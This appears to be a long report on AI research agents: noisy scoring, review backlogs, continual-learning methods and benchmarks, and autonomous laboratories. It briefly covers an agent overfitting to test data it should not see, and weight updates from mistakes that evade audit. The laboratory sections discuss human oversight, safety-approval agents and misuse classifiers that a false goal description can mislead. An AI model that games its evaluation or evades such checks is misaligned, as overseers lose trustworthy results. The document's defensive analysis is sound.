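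Repeat runs don't catch every false improvement. A change may score well every time because it suits the particular text or images used for scoring, yet fail on others. The remedy is a held-out test on data that played no part in choosing the winner. The agent must not see the result while it is still searching, or it will start selecting changes that happen to suit the test data too. In TasteVal, the model sees one score during the run, and its final result comes from a separate test set.

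Both remedies are standard practice in machine learning, but agents don't reliably use them. In the strongest human attempts on TasteVal, people first measured how much identical runs varied, and later ignored any single-run gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Safdar and Saadeldin's instructions suggested tests with several seeds, but their agent never proposed one on its own. In its final phase, it tried 18 ideas on a large image collection and gained 0.26 percentage points. If identical runs varied with a standard deviation of about 0.14 points, the best of 18 changes with no real effect would be expected to show about the same gain. A developer can avoid relying on the agent's judgement by having the software automatically repeat every run that appears to set a record.

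### More results than people can check

Gusev and Bernal Neira's swarms of agents produced so much output that it left the two researchers with months of reviewing. The agents worked on five areas of optimisation theory and physical science, and proposed laboratory experiments in a sixth. A fresh agent reviewed every result, and Lean or a similar program checked some of the proofs, but the researchers still don't know what share of the unchecked work is correct or new.

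Once agents produce results faster than reviewers can check them, a longer run mainly adds to the backlog. If agents produce 50 results a week and reviewers can check five, reviewers will still check only five when the agents' output doubles. Reviewers can do better by checking the most important results first, but they need a reliable way to identify them.

Working scientists still keep most of the time that AI saves them, even after checking its output. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Of the scientists whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking what it produced. Checking is likely to be a heavier burden for people who supervise swarms, because they did not watch the work develop and have to reconstruct it afterwards.

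Outside reviewers often lack the records they need to check a system's findings. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released their code. Only 38% had released the random seeds or step-by-step records needed to reproduce a run, and only 38% reported any method for checking that their findings were new. The two raters agreed less often about novelty than about released files, so the novelty figure is less certain. For most of these systems, a reviewer could rerun the code but could not check how the agent reached its published result or how many failed attempts came before it.

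## Does the agent keep what it learns?

Each new autoresearch run starts with an empty results file, so the agent may spend its first night repeating experiments that failed a week earlier. A scientist would remember at least some of them. To do the same, an agent has to store its experience somewhere that lasts and then use it well.

### Where experience can go

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, treats all learning after deployment as one kind of update:

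(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ is the model's weights, s is everything the agent keeps outside them, e is new experience, and U is the procedure that turns experience into changes. In most current agents θ never changes, so the agent can learn only through changes to s.

The easiest place for an agent to keep what it learns is its context, the text the model can draw on when it produces the next word. Every instruction, error message and test result enters the context. A model can pick up a new notation or the layout of an unfamiliar program this way, which researchers call in-context learning. The context lasts until the session ends. If space runs out first, coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex replace older material with a summary, and the agent can no longer see any detail the summary left out. A person can read the whole context, and can undo its effects on the model by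 starting a new session.

Notes and logs that the agent writes to a file or database last until someone deletes them. A later session loads the file or searches it for relevant entries, and a person can correct a false line without touching the rest. But a note has no effect unless the agent finds it when it is relevant, and it may be out of date by then.

An agent can also save working code or a "skill", which is a set of instructions for one type of task, often with scripts attached. It uses a skill by loading the instructions and running any scripts. Version control can show who changed a skill and restore the old version, but a subtle fault will affect every task that uses the skill until somebody notices. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests this form of storage with five streams of 100 subtasks each. After every subtask, the agent receives feedback and may create or revise skills. The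 benchmark compares its results with those of an agent that does each subtask independently.

The weights are the hardest place to write to and to inspect. Only training changes them, but the model uses what they hold without a separate retrieval step, because they affect everything it produces. New knowledge lasts until later training overwrites it. Developers can't read a new fact directly from the weights, so they have to test the model's behaviour to find out what it learned. To undo an update, they can restore an earlier copy of the weights, but this also removes everything else the model has learned since.

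### What deployed systems do

A frontier model's weights stay fixed after release, according to Transformer's early 2026 article *Teaching AI to learn*. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting a separate database. The leading agents still worked in much the same way in October, when *Continual Learning Exam* described products such as Codex and Claude Cowork as following human-designed procedures for memory and skills, which leave the agent some choice about what to keep.

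One exception is Composer, a model that Cursor, the maker of a code editor, has trained on data from live use, with new versions as often as every five hours. This is continual learning in the weights, but the company runs the training, individual agents don't decide what to remember, and all users share the result.

AI companies may have better methods that they haven't released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" during 2026. A transcript attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, instead describes it as a major unresolved research challenge. The transcript is weak evidence even of Liang's own views, because DeepSeek has not confirmed it, according to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research*. Software transcribed the recording, which reportedly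 came from an investor meeting in May, and the English version doesn't identify the speakers.

Companies have a good reason to keep a model's weights fixed while people use it. If every conversation changed the weights, malicious users could teach the model to misbehave, and even well-meaning users could make it lose abilities.

### Catastrophic forgetting

This loss of old abilities is called catastrophic forgetting, and researchers described it in neural networks as early as 1989. It happens because a network stores many skills in the same weights.

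A model with two weights can show the problem. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In task A, the input (1, 0) should give 1. Training starts with both weights at 0 and ends with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which gives the correct output.

In task B, the input (1, 1) should give 0. The model currently gives 1, so training lowers both weights equally until they reach 0.5 and −0.5. Task B is now correct, but the output for task A has fallen from 1 to 0.5. The model could do both tasks, since the weights 1 and −1 solve them exactly, but training on B alone stopped at 0.5 and −0.5 because those weights already solve B.

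There are three common remedies, and all of them work here:

- Replay mixes old examples with the new ones. If training alternates between A and B, the only weights that satisfy both are 1 and −1.
- A penalty discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, adds (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)² to the training loss, where wᵢ* is the old value of a weight, Fᵢ is its estimated importance and λ is the strength of the penalty. Task A never used w₂, so F₂ is 0 and training can change it freely. It leaves w₁ at 1 and moves w₂ to −1.
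- An adapter leaves the original weights alone and stores the change separately. The base model stays at (1, 0), and an adapter of (−0.5, −0.5) is switched on only for task B.

The remedies are harder to use in a model with billions of weights. Replay needs the old data, or a good substitute for it, and takes more computing as the list of old skills grows. Penalties depend on rough estimates of each weight's importance, and after many tasks there may be few unimportant weights left to change. Adapters greatly reduce how many numbers have to be trained. The popular form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to a large grid of weights as the product of two thin ones. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 8 needs about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.4%. But a small adapter suits small changes. Transformer compares adapters to sticky notes in a cookbook,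 which could never turn it into a motorcycle repair manual. Something also has to choose the right adapter for each task.

### A model that teaches itself

The usual way to teach a model a new skill is supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce an expert's answers word for word. The model would rarely have produced those words on its own, so training has to change its weights a good deal.

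Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a gentler method that uses the same model in two roles. The "student" sees only a question. The "teacher" sees the question together with an expert's example answer. The student writes its own answer, and training then moves the student's probabilities towards those the teacher gives for the same text. In its basic form, the method minimises

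D = E[log(π(y | x) / π(y | x, c))]

where x is the question, c is the expert's example, y is an answer that the student wrote, and π is the probability that the model gives to that answer. D is zero when the example no longer makes any difference, which means that the student has absorbed it. In effect, the method moves a lesson from the context into the weights.

This works only if the teacher is good. On a test of choosing the right software tool, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 solved 42% of problems without an example and 100% when shown one. The teacher's answers also diverged less from the original model's (0.68) than did those of a model trained by ordinary fine-tuning (1.26).

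Shenfeld and colleagues then taught one model to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, one skill after another. The model kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with ordinary fine-tuning each skill declined sharply once training moved on to the next.

They also used about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles to teach the model about natural disasters in 2025, after its original training data ended. Some questions were about the facts themselves, and others depended on them indirectly, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year.

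| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 0% |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Original model given the right article each time | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation did almost as well as giving the model the correct article, which a real search system would sometimes fail to find. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. The trained model still forgot some of what it had known, and it occasionally began an answer with "Based on the text" when it had been given no text.

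Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. On the science questions, it scored lower than ordinary fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but four points higher with 7 billion and seven points higher with 14 billion. This makes sense because the method depends on how well the model learns from an example in its context.

*Learning without Overwriting* (2026), a mathematical analysis, finds little difference between the two methods when a model learns a single task. It also finds a trade-off between accuracy on that task and retention of earlier knowledge. Shenfeld and colleagues did see higher accuracy on single tasks, so the theory is incomplete, but both papers suggest that self-distillation is most useful when a model learns several tasks in sequence.

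The greatest obstacle for a research agent is that the method needs an expert's example for each training question. An agent whose experiment has just failed has no such example. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from imperfect examples and ordinary user conversations to future work.

### Fast and slow memory

Another approach changes the design of the network. *Nested Learning*, a Google paper (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), observes that a standard language model has memory at two extremes of update frequency. Its attention mechanism responds to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone. Its feed-forward layers, which hold much of the knowledge from training, never change after training ends.

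Their "continuum memory system" fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds. Block ℓ collects its errors over a chunk of C tokens and then makes one change:

new weights = old weights − Σ (learning rate × error signal)

Each update to a block sums over a chunk of tokens, and the block stays fixed between updates. If one block updates every 500 tokens and another every 50,000, the fast block changes 100 times for each change in the slow one. If the fast block overwrites something useful, the slow block may still hold it, and in some versions of the design the knowledge can pass back to the fast block.

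Behrouz and colleagues tested the idea by modifying Llama 3 models with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The models had to sort text into categories introduced in stages, including 150 kinds of user request and 77 kinds of banking query. The modified models were more accurate than those using elastic weight consolidation, plain in-context learning or a method with an external learner. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages with very little written material. Models using ordinary in-context learning lost much of their ability to translate the first language when they learned the second, while a version with three memory levels kept nearly all of it.

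The result is promising but a long way from an agent that improves at research. Sorting banking queries needs no new skill. The largest model built entirely on the new design, called Hope, had only 1.3 billion parameters. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the method was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". People still had to prepare the data and decide which parts of the model should update and when. Behrouz doubted that the work was enough to solve continual learning.

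### Training while reading

Test-time training also changes weights during use, but mainly to handle long documents. Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, let a model attend only to the most recent 8,000 tokens. To retain something of the earlier text, the model trains on it while reading. After every 1,000 tokens it takes one step:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average gradient of the prediction loss over the last 1,000 tokens)

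W is the set of weights that may change and η is the learning rate. Only feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that protects the original knowledge. The initial training prepares the model for these updates by optimizing the starting weights to predict well after the model has adapted to a text.

The model, which had 3 billion parameters and was trained on 164 billion tokens, predicted text slightly better than one that could attend to the whole document, at every length up to 128,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it also processed text 2.7 times faster, but its training was 3.4 times slower at the short lengths where most training takes place.

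The model kept the gist of a document but not the details. It found a password hidden in 128,000 tokens 6% of the time, compared with 99% for a model with full attention. The 8,000-token window covers about 6% of such a document, and a model with the same window but no test-time training scored 7%, so the weight updates seem to have contributed nothing to exact recall. That would be a serious weakness in a research agent that needs to remember which learning rates it has tried, but the agent could keep such details in a log.

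The model's weights change during training on a document, but they return to their starting values for each new one, so the model doesn't keep what it learns. Behrouz and colleagues therefore classify test-time training as a form of in-context learning.

### Models that write their own lessons

In self-editing, the model helps choose what it trains on. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as a procedure that a system writes to change itself so that it does better at a task. The procedure could in principle be any code, but in practice the model writes training data and picks settings such as the learning rate, and a fixed program does the training.

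*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) introduced SEAL, the best-known version. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model received visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and wrote 15 self-edits for each training puzzle. The researchers applied each edit to a separate copy of the model, checked whether that copy could solve the puzzle, and trained the original to produce more edits like the successful ones. On new puzzles, 72.5% of its self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without this training. The model solved none of the new puzzles without self-edits.

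The test used eight new puzzles with five edits each, so the scores correspond to 29 and 8 successes out of 40. The researchers had chosen puzzles that the small model could solve with the right training. Because every edit went into a fresh copy of the model, the experiment shows that a model can learn to write useful lessons for itself, but not that it can accumulate them.

### Remembering or rereading

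An agent with a long log can appear to have learned a lot when it is only looking things up. Repeating the test without the log shows the difference, because an agent that relies on the log will no longer perform well. The self-distilled model could still answer questions about the 2025 disasters without the articles, so it had retained the facts.

Rereading the log is often good enough, and people can read it too. But rereading takes more computation as the log grows, and the agent has to find the relevant part every time. Some of a researcher's skill may also be hard to write down.

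*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents improve with experience of any kind. It covers six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. Each has hidden patterns that an agent can discover only by working on a series of related problems. In one task, the agent answers 40 questions about a database with deliberately obscure column names, and scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the tables change, so some of what it has learned becomes wrong.

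Every system also does the problems without any memory of earlier ones. The measure of learning is

gain = (score with memory − score without memory) / (maximum score − score without memory)

An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%. Measuring the gain this way keeps a strong model from scoring well for what it could already do.

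Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the entire history in its context gained the most, 25.4%. The same model with a notepad gained 18.2%. GPT-5.4 with a more elaborate system that maintained a playbook of lessons gained 8.6% at about twice the cost. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the history in context works better than dedicated memory systems. This is true on average, but GPT-5.4 gained almost the same amount with an automatic memory called Mem0 (20.2%) as with its full history (20.1%).

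The best learner in the test reread everything, which was possible because each series had only tens of problems. This wouldn't work for a year of research. Agents also held on to early mistakes despite contradictory feedback. Some adapted well within one version of a task but carried almost nothing over to the next. The benchmark included no method that changes a model's weights, and newer models have come out since.

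*Continual Learning Exam* uses longer professional assignments. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. The best of 17 systems, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the levels and finished 23.3% of the tasks, even with feedback and a second try at each failed level. These scores look low partly because an agent that fails a level also misses all the later levels in that task. An agent that passed 75% of the levels it reached, without improving, would pass about 46% of all levels and finish 24% of the tasks. The totals can't show whether experience helped, because there is no comparison with an agent that forgets.

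### Do research agents improve from task to task?

The most relevant test for automated research is in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. It ran five agents on series of three to five related machine-learning problems, such as forecasting electricity use at different sites, with 30 minutes per problem. One version of each agent kept its session and files throughout a series, while another started afresh on each problem.

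The study measured the agent's final result and how quickly it got there. To measure speed, it averaged the agent's best score so far over the 30 minutes. An agent that reaches a final score of 80 after five minutes averages 67, while one that takes ten minutes to reach the same score averages 53. The table shows how many points each agent gained by keeping its experience.

| Agent | Gain in average score over time | Gain in final result |
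|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.9 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Experience gave the agents an early lead that mostly disappeared. A quarter of the way through, agents with memory led those without it by 24 points on average, and by the deadline the lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. With memory, Kimi K3 produced its first working solution nine minutes sooner. But after the researchers adjusted for when each agent found its first solution and how good it was, experience did not improve any agent's search.

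Most of these figures come from a single pair of runs. In three repeats with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain in average score varied by up to 7.1 points, which is more than that model's gain. Only the gains for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are clearly larger than 7.1 points, though all five gains were positive, which is somewhat reassuring.

A further experiment tested what kind of memory helped. Each task began with a new session, and the agent received only "insight cards", its own summaries of earlier experiments, from either related or unrelated tasks. Related cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but slowed their progress afterwards. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as related ones, so the useful part may have been general advice on running experiments. Very specific cards sometimes led Sonnet to stick with a weaker type of model.

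Half an hour per problem is short, and saving nine minutes on setup matters little in a week-long project. But five tasks give an agent few chances to learn, and on the artificial tasks, most agents' advantage grew as the series went on. Over several hundred tasks, an agent might improve much more, or it might accumulate many more outdated notes.

### Is there a continual learning overhang?

Some people think existing models could do far more if they kept what they learned. On this view, the models have an "overhang" of unused ability that one missing technique could suddenly make usable.

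Models already store more facts than any person knows and can learn a new pattern from a few examples in their context, but most of the experiments they run don't change their weights. If a company found a reliable way to train models on those experiments, every copy could benefit at once. Abilities that Patel expects to take years might then arrive soon after the discovery, without a larger model or a new data centre.

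Self-distillation gives this argument some support. The models could already learn from context, and a fairly simple method used that ability to give them lasting knowledge. The method's advantage grew with model size up to 14 billion parameters, the largest size Shenfeld and colleagues tested. If the trend continues, frontier models should be much better at teaching themselves.

Interference is the most obvious objection. Keeping three skills is much easier than keeping thousands, and a small loss with each update could add up over a year of daily training. None of these experiments ran long enough to show whether it does.

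Storing and running a model costs more if each user has a separate copy of the weights. An 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes, so copies for a million users would need 16 petabytes. Separate copies would also be slower and more expensive to run, because companies couldn't process many users' requests together on the same weights. Adapters need less storage than full copies. A single update shared by everybody avoids the storage problem, but it can't include one customer's private information.

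Data quality may be harder to fix. Most working sessions don't end with a clear verdict on which steps were right. If an agent trains on its own conclusions, it will also train on its mistakes, including changes that only looked good by luck. These errors are much harder to find in the weights than in a log.

There may also be less unused ability than the argument assumes. If Nathan Lambert is right that better access to context can largely substitute for learning, companies are already gradually putting that ability to use. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents with the best results from a fresh start, did not get better final results when they kept their experience, perhaps because they already did well without it.

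A sudden jump therefore looks possible but less likely than a series of smaller ones, as companies combine notes, adapters and more frequent training. Automated AI research could be an exception. The company doing it owns the logs and can afford the computing, and the experiment loop scores every attempt. If the scores are accurate, they remove much of the uncertainty about which attempts to learn from.

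## How far automated experiments reach into physical laboratories

An agent learns best from its experiments when it gets many accurate scores, and a physical laboratory produces far fewer than a computer. Autoresearch could run about 105,000 five-minute experiments a year on one machine, while a greenhouse with four compartments would finish eight if each crop took six months.

The loop is the same as in software, except that robots or instruments carry out each experiment and sensors measure the result. But a laboratory has no equivalent of Git for undoing a bad change. A robot usually can't separate two liquids it has mixed by mistake, and every failed attempt uses up material that somebody has to replace.

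### Noise, samples and silent faults

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts the cheap checks of mathematics and programming with biomedical tests, which are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Noisy measurements widen this difference because the uncertainty in an average falls with the square root of the number of repeats, so halving it takes four times as many experiments. Nine repeats of a promising autoresearch change take 45 minutes, while nine repeats of a crop would occupy all four greenhouse compartments for more than a year. *ChemWorld* (2026), which describes a simulated chemistry laboratory for agents, notes that sample supply, instrument access and the wait for results limit repetition in real laboratories.

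Faults are also harder to find. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of biological experiments. The autoresearch user who lost four hours to an altered learning rate could trace the cause in the logs, but a contaminated sample may leave no record. Scientists often notice such faults through experience they never write down. Google DeepMind points out in an essay that models lack this craft knowledge, such as how to get a cell line to grow.

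Some physical experiments avoid most of these problems. In *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent*, Bauer, Whalen and colleagues (2026) gave an agent brief instructions and control of instruments that measure electrical currents at very low temperatures. The agent planned the measurements, ran them for up to six days at a time, analysed the data and wrote a report. Among other things, it measured how strongly an electron's spin affects its energy in a single layer of molybdenum disulfide (MoS₂). Electrical measurements normally leave the sample intact, so an agent can repeat a doubtful measurement almost as it could in software.

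Making or growing something new is harder to automate. According to reviews that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, autonomous laboratories produce real results, but each works on a set objective with purpose-built equipment. Handling solids, scaling up and maintenance are recurring obstacles.

### A robot scientist that studies yeast

Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, later developed a second one, Eve, for drug discovery. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Eve combined automated tests of chemical compounds with machine learning that chose which compounds to test next. *Closed-loop cycles of experiment design, execution, and learning* (2019) reports that Eve was also used in three partly automated rounds of improving a computer model of the diauxic shift, in which yeast changes its metabolism as its preferred sugar runs out.

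King's group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now added language models and automated reasoning to Eve. According to the announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the researchers first gave the system knowledge about brewer's yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and the results of earlier studies. The system used this knowledge to choose biological questions and recommend experiments, then used the results to refine its understanding.

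Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, write that language models often struggle with logical structure, so they surrounded theirs with a "logical scaffold". One part is relational learning, which searches a body of facts for rules that connect them, such as links between genes and the molecules a cell makes. The scaffold also restricts the agents to a fixed scientific vocabulary and to experiments the laboratory can perform. Automated equipment then grows the yeast and measures the small molecules in it (metabolomics).

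Chalmers presents the results as new biological knowledge, but its announcement names no particular finding, so the importance of the discoveries is hard to judge. In the same announcement, King says people remain essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and overseeing the ethics of the work. *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, apparently an earlier account of the same method, describes automating only "parts of experimental design".

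Yeast also suits this approach because biologists have studied it for so long that the system has many facts to reason from, and because laboratories already have robots that can grow it. The approach might do much worse on an organism that few people have studied.

### Gemini at the laboratory bench

Google's work covers more fields, with more human help in some than in others. Its Co-Scientist, a group of agents built on Gemini models, originally proposed hypotheses for people to test. In August 2026, Schmidgall and colleagues extended it to experiments and connected it to a partly automated reactor that grows thin materials from vapour (*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*).

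Within minutes, the system adapted growth recipes to the laboratory's equipment for three semiconductors that form sheets a single layer thick: MoS₂, which Bauer and colleagues' agent measured, and the related compounds MoSe₂ and WS₂. All three materials grew at the first attempt.

Scientists already knew how to make these materials, so the achievement was adapting a recipe to a particular laboratory, which can take a person many failed attempts. This is useful when each failure uses up time and material. But three successes are too few to establish a success rate, since a method that worked only half the time would succeed three times in a row in one case out of eight.

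In a harder task, Co-Scientist designed a safer way to make an MXene, one of a family of very thin layered materials normally made by a hazardous process. The experiment produced a layered material with a structure similar to an MXene's, but Schmidgall and colleagues have yet to confirm how its atoms are arranged. The work took 25 rounds of human feedback, according to TechFeed, a Japanese news site summarising a report in The Decoder. People led the materials work and collaborated with the system in biology, while only the computer science ran autonomously.

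In October, Google described another system, which designs molecules and tests them with a robot that handles liquids. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* reports that this work led to proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets. According to a Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (Zhang, 2026), the software maintains a "digital twin" to prevent accidents. This continually updated computer model of the workbench tracks the robot arm's position, the liquid in each container and the supply of pipette tips. Before sending a command, the software checks for problems such as a collision, an empty container or the wrong type of container. It also saves video and a log of every action for people to review.

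These checks can confirm that the robot did what the agent asked, but the agent may still misread the result. In a search for molecules that recognise the protein myoglobin, the system seemed to have found a better one, but control experiments showed that it did not recognise myoglobin. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better. Without the controls, it would have based its next designs on a false result. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still review the designs, check the plans and supervise the robot.

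### A year in a simulated greenhouse

These demonstrations report successes but seldom compare the agent with a simpler method. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) makes this comparison in a simulation of experiments that take months. An agent runs four greenhouse compartments for a year and chooses six settings for each crop, including day and night temperature, carbon dioxide and hours of artificial light. Each crop takes 180 days, and the agent gets nothing for a crop it stops early. The agent doesn't know the exact plant variety or how the building behaves, so it has to learn about the site from its own crops.

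At the end, the agent recommends one set of settings. The score is the average profit per square metre in three years of weather that the agent has not seen, with a January and a July planting in each:

score = (1/6) × sum of the profits from the six crops

Ding and Feng tested three low-cost language models on 48 new sites and compared them with an optimisation program. They fixed their main tests in advance, which makes it harder to pick favourable results afterwards. The table shows average scores, in euros per square metre, for runs in which the agents could read sensors while the crops grew.

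| Method | Before any experiments | After a year |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation program | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |

A standard grower's setting scores 29.34 without any experiments, so after a year of work the language models were about where an ordinary grower would start. The optimisation program began with that setting and improved on it by 4.28. DeepSeek finished 5.6 euros behind the program, and about 4.0 of that gap existed before the first crop. GLM started only 1.0 euro behind and finished 4.0 behind, so most of its deficit came from the search.

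The models also used the greenhouse inflexibly. In at least 94% of these runs, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished, so the sensor readings could not affect what they planted next. This may have made little difference to their results, since the optimisation program planted some crops in mid-season and gained nothing from the readings either. When Ding and Feng gave the evidence from 64 completed runs to other methods, those methods did not make significantly better recommendations. The models' weakness is more likely to be in where they began and which settings they tried.

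The result is weaker evidence against language models than the table suggests, because the optimisation program was not a standard one. After a year of experiments in a pilot test, ordinary Bayesian optimisation recommended a setting that did 7.30 euros worse than the grower's. Ding and Feng replaced it with a program that starts from the grower's setting, searches nearby and uses a statistical model fitted to 788 earlier simulated crops. The language models received neither the starting point nor the fitted model.

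The study also doesn't settle what frontier models can do, because Ding and Feng tested none of the leading ones. They switched off DeepSeek's extended reasoning and capped GLM's, and two year-long runs from the same starting plan together cost between five and eight cents. The size of the gap depends on the simulated building. When they increased the heat exchanged through the side walls at 16 sites, the models went from 3.0–5.2 euros behind to between 2.2 euros behind and 0.3 euros ahead. The simulator failed a check against outside data on temperature and humidity, so the scores may not carry over to a real greenhouse.

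A bug in the study's own software passed the greenhouse settings to the optimisation program in the wrong order. This caused no crash but lowered the program's average score to 31.10. After Ding and Feng fixed the bug and repeated the affected runs, the program's lead over the language models at least roughly doubled. A fair next test would give a frontier model the grower's setting and plenty of time to reason.

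### The people who fix the robots

At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them in ovens and examine the results with X-rays, and an AI agent uses each result to help choose the next experiment. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the laboratory works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher. But a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty supply can stop it overnight, and the robots can't always restart themselves. A graduate student then receives an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

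How often people must step in depends on the equipment and the length of the run. In August 2026, Anthropic opened its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to control laboratory devices, to a first group of users. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, used the standard to have an agent write a program that returns a laser to its exact frequency when the laser drifts. Anthropic reports that the program succeeds without human help 99.3% of the time.

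Even that would not be enough for a long run. If an experiment had 100 steps, each with a 99.3% chance of succeeding without help, the chance of finishing without a person would be

0.993¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.50

About half of all runs would need a person to intervene. With 1,000 steps, fewer than one run in 1,000 would finish without help. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a robot can retry some of them, but a laboratory needs extremely reliable equipment before people can leave it unattended for weeks.

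Some repairs require understanding what has gone wrong. When samples foamed during a protein test at the drug company Genentech, Claude treated the resulting errors as software bugs until the researchers told it that the cause was physical.

A lot of the human work comes before the first experiment. *Embodied Science* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how much labour it takes to calibrate automated laboratories, debug their procedures and adapt them to new experiments. Anthropic's standard is meant to reduce part of this work by cutting the time to connect devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Carnegie Mellon University used it to run a series of dose tests about three times faster than before. Anthropic chose which early results to publish, so these may not be typical.

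People also have to check what the robots found. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, which running more experiments would not have answered. The journal *Nature* later corrected the paper.

### Does a slow laboratory protect people?

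Physical delays limit research just as scarce computing power does in the bottleneck model. A million agents can't make a crop grow faster, although they could run trials in a thousand greenhouses at once if people built them. An agent that improves quickly at programming may therefore improve much more slowly at biology or materials science.

The delay can also protect people. Someone who checked an autoresearch run once a week would find about 2,000 completed experiments, while a SlowLab crop planted at the last check would still have more than 24 weeks to grow. The slow growth leaves time to question the plan and stop it. The protection is weaker when the harm happens immediately, such as when a robot damages an instrument or destroys the only sample.

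Laboratory experiments can also be checked at several points, because someone has to approve the work, supply the materials and operate the equipment. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), people built the apparatus and set its operating limits, and a separate safety agent had to approve each experiment before it began. Anthropic's standard also records the safety limits that each device will enforce.

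Such limits guard mainly against accidents. They can stop an arm from hitting a container or an oven from overheating, but they can't be used to judge whether an experiment's purpose is acceptable. Some research is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge could help or harm people. A dual-use experiment may stay within every operating limit and still be dangerous because of what someone could do with the result.

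Remote laboratories make an experiment's purpose harder to judge. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks had a model design biology experiments that Ginkgo's robots carried out. An agent with this kind of access needs no laboratory of its own. The company that owns the robots can refuse a job, but only if its staff understand what the job is for, which may not be clear from a list of robot commands. Staff who see only one part of a larger project will find it even harder to work out.

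Better agents will also need fewer experiments. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a 2025 review, describes a government laboratory whose robots took instructions from another organisation's control system. The system improved a test of enzyme activity after trying 7% of the possible combinations of settings. Google's three semiconductors needed one attempt each. Running fewer experiments saves money in ordinary research, but also removes some of the trial and error that would slow a person with bad intentions.

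Developers have begun to add checks against misuse. Google DeepMind (2026) tests its Co-Scientist for misuse in dual-use science and uses classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories, to flag unethical research goals. A false description of the goal can mislead a classifier, so remote laboratories would benefit from verifying who their customers are and having an expert review sensitive work before it starts. Anthropic says it is still developing its safeguards against physical misuse and will publish what it learns when it open-sources its standard.

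Repairs also give people an unplanned chance to notice other problems. A student who logs in at night to free a jammed rack may see that the experiment itself looks wrong. As robots learn to recover from their own faults, people will intervene less often, and laboratories will have to schedule reviews to replace these incidental checks.

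## Does safe behaviour survive long runs and continued learning?

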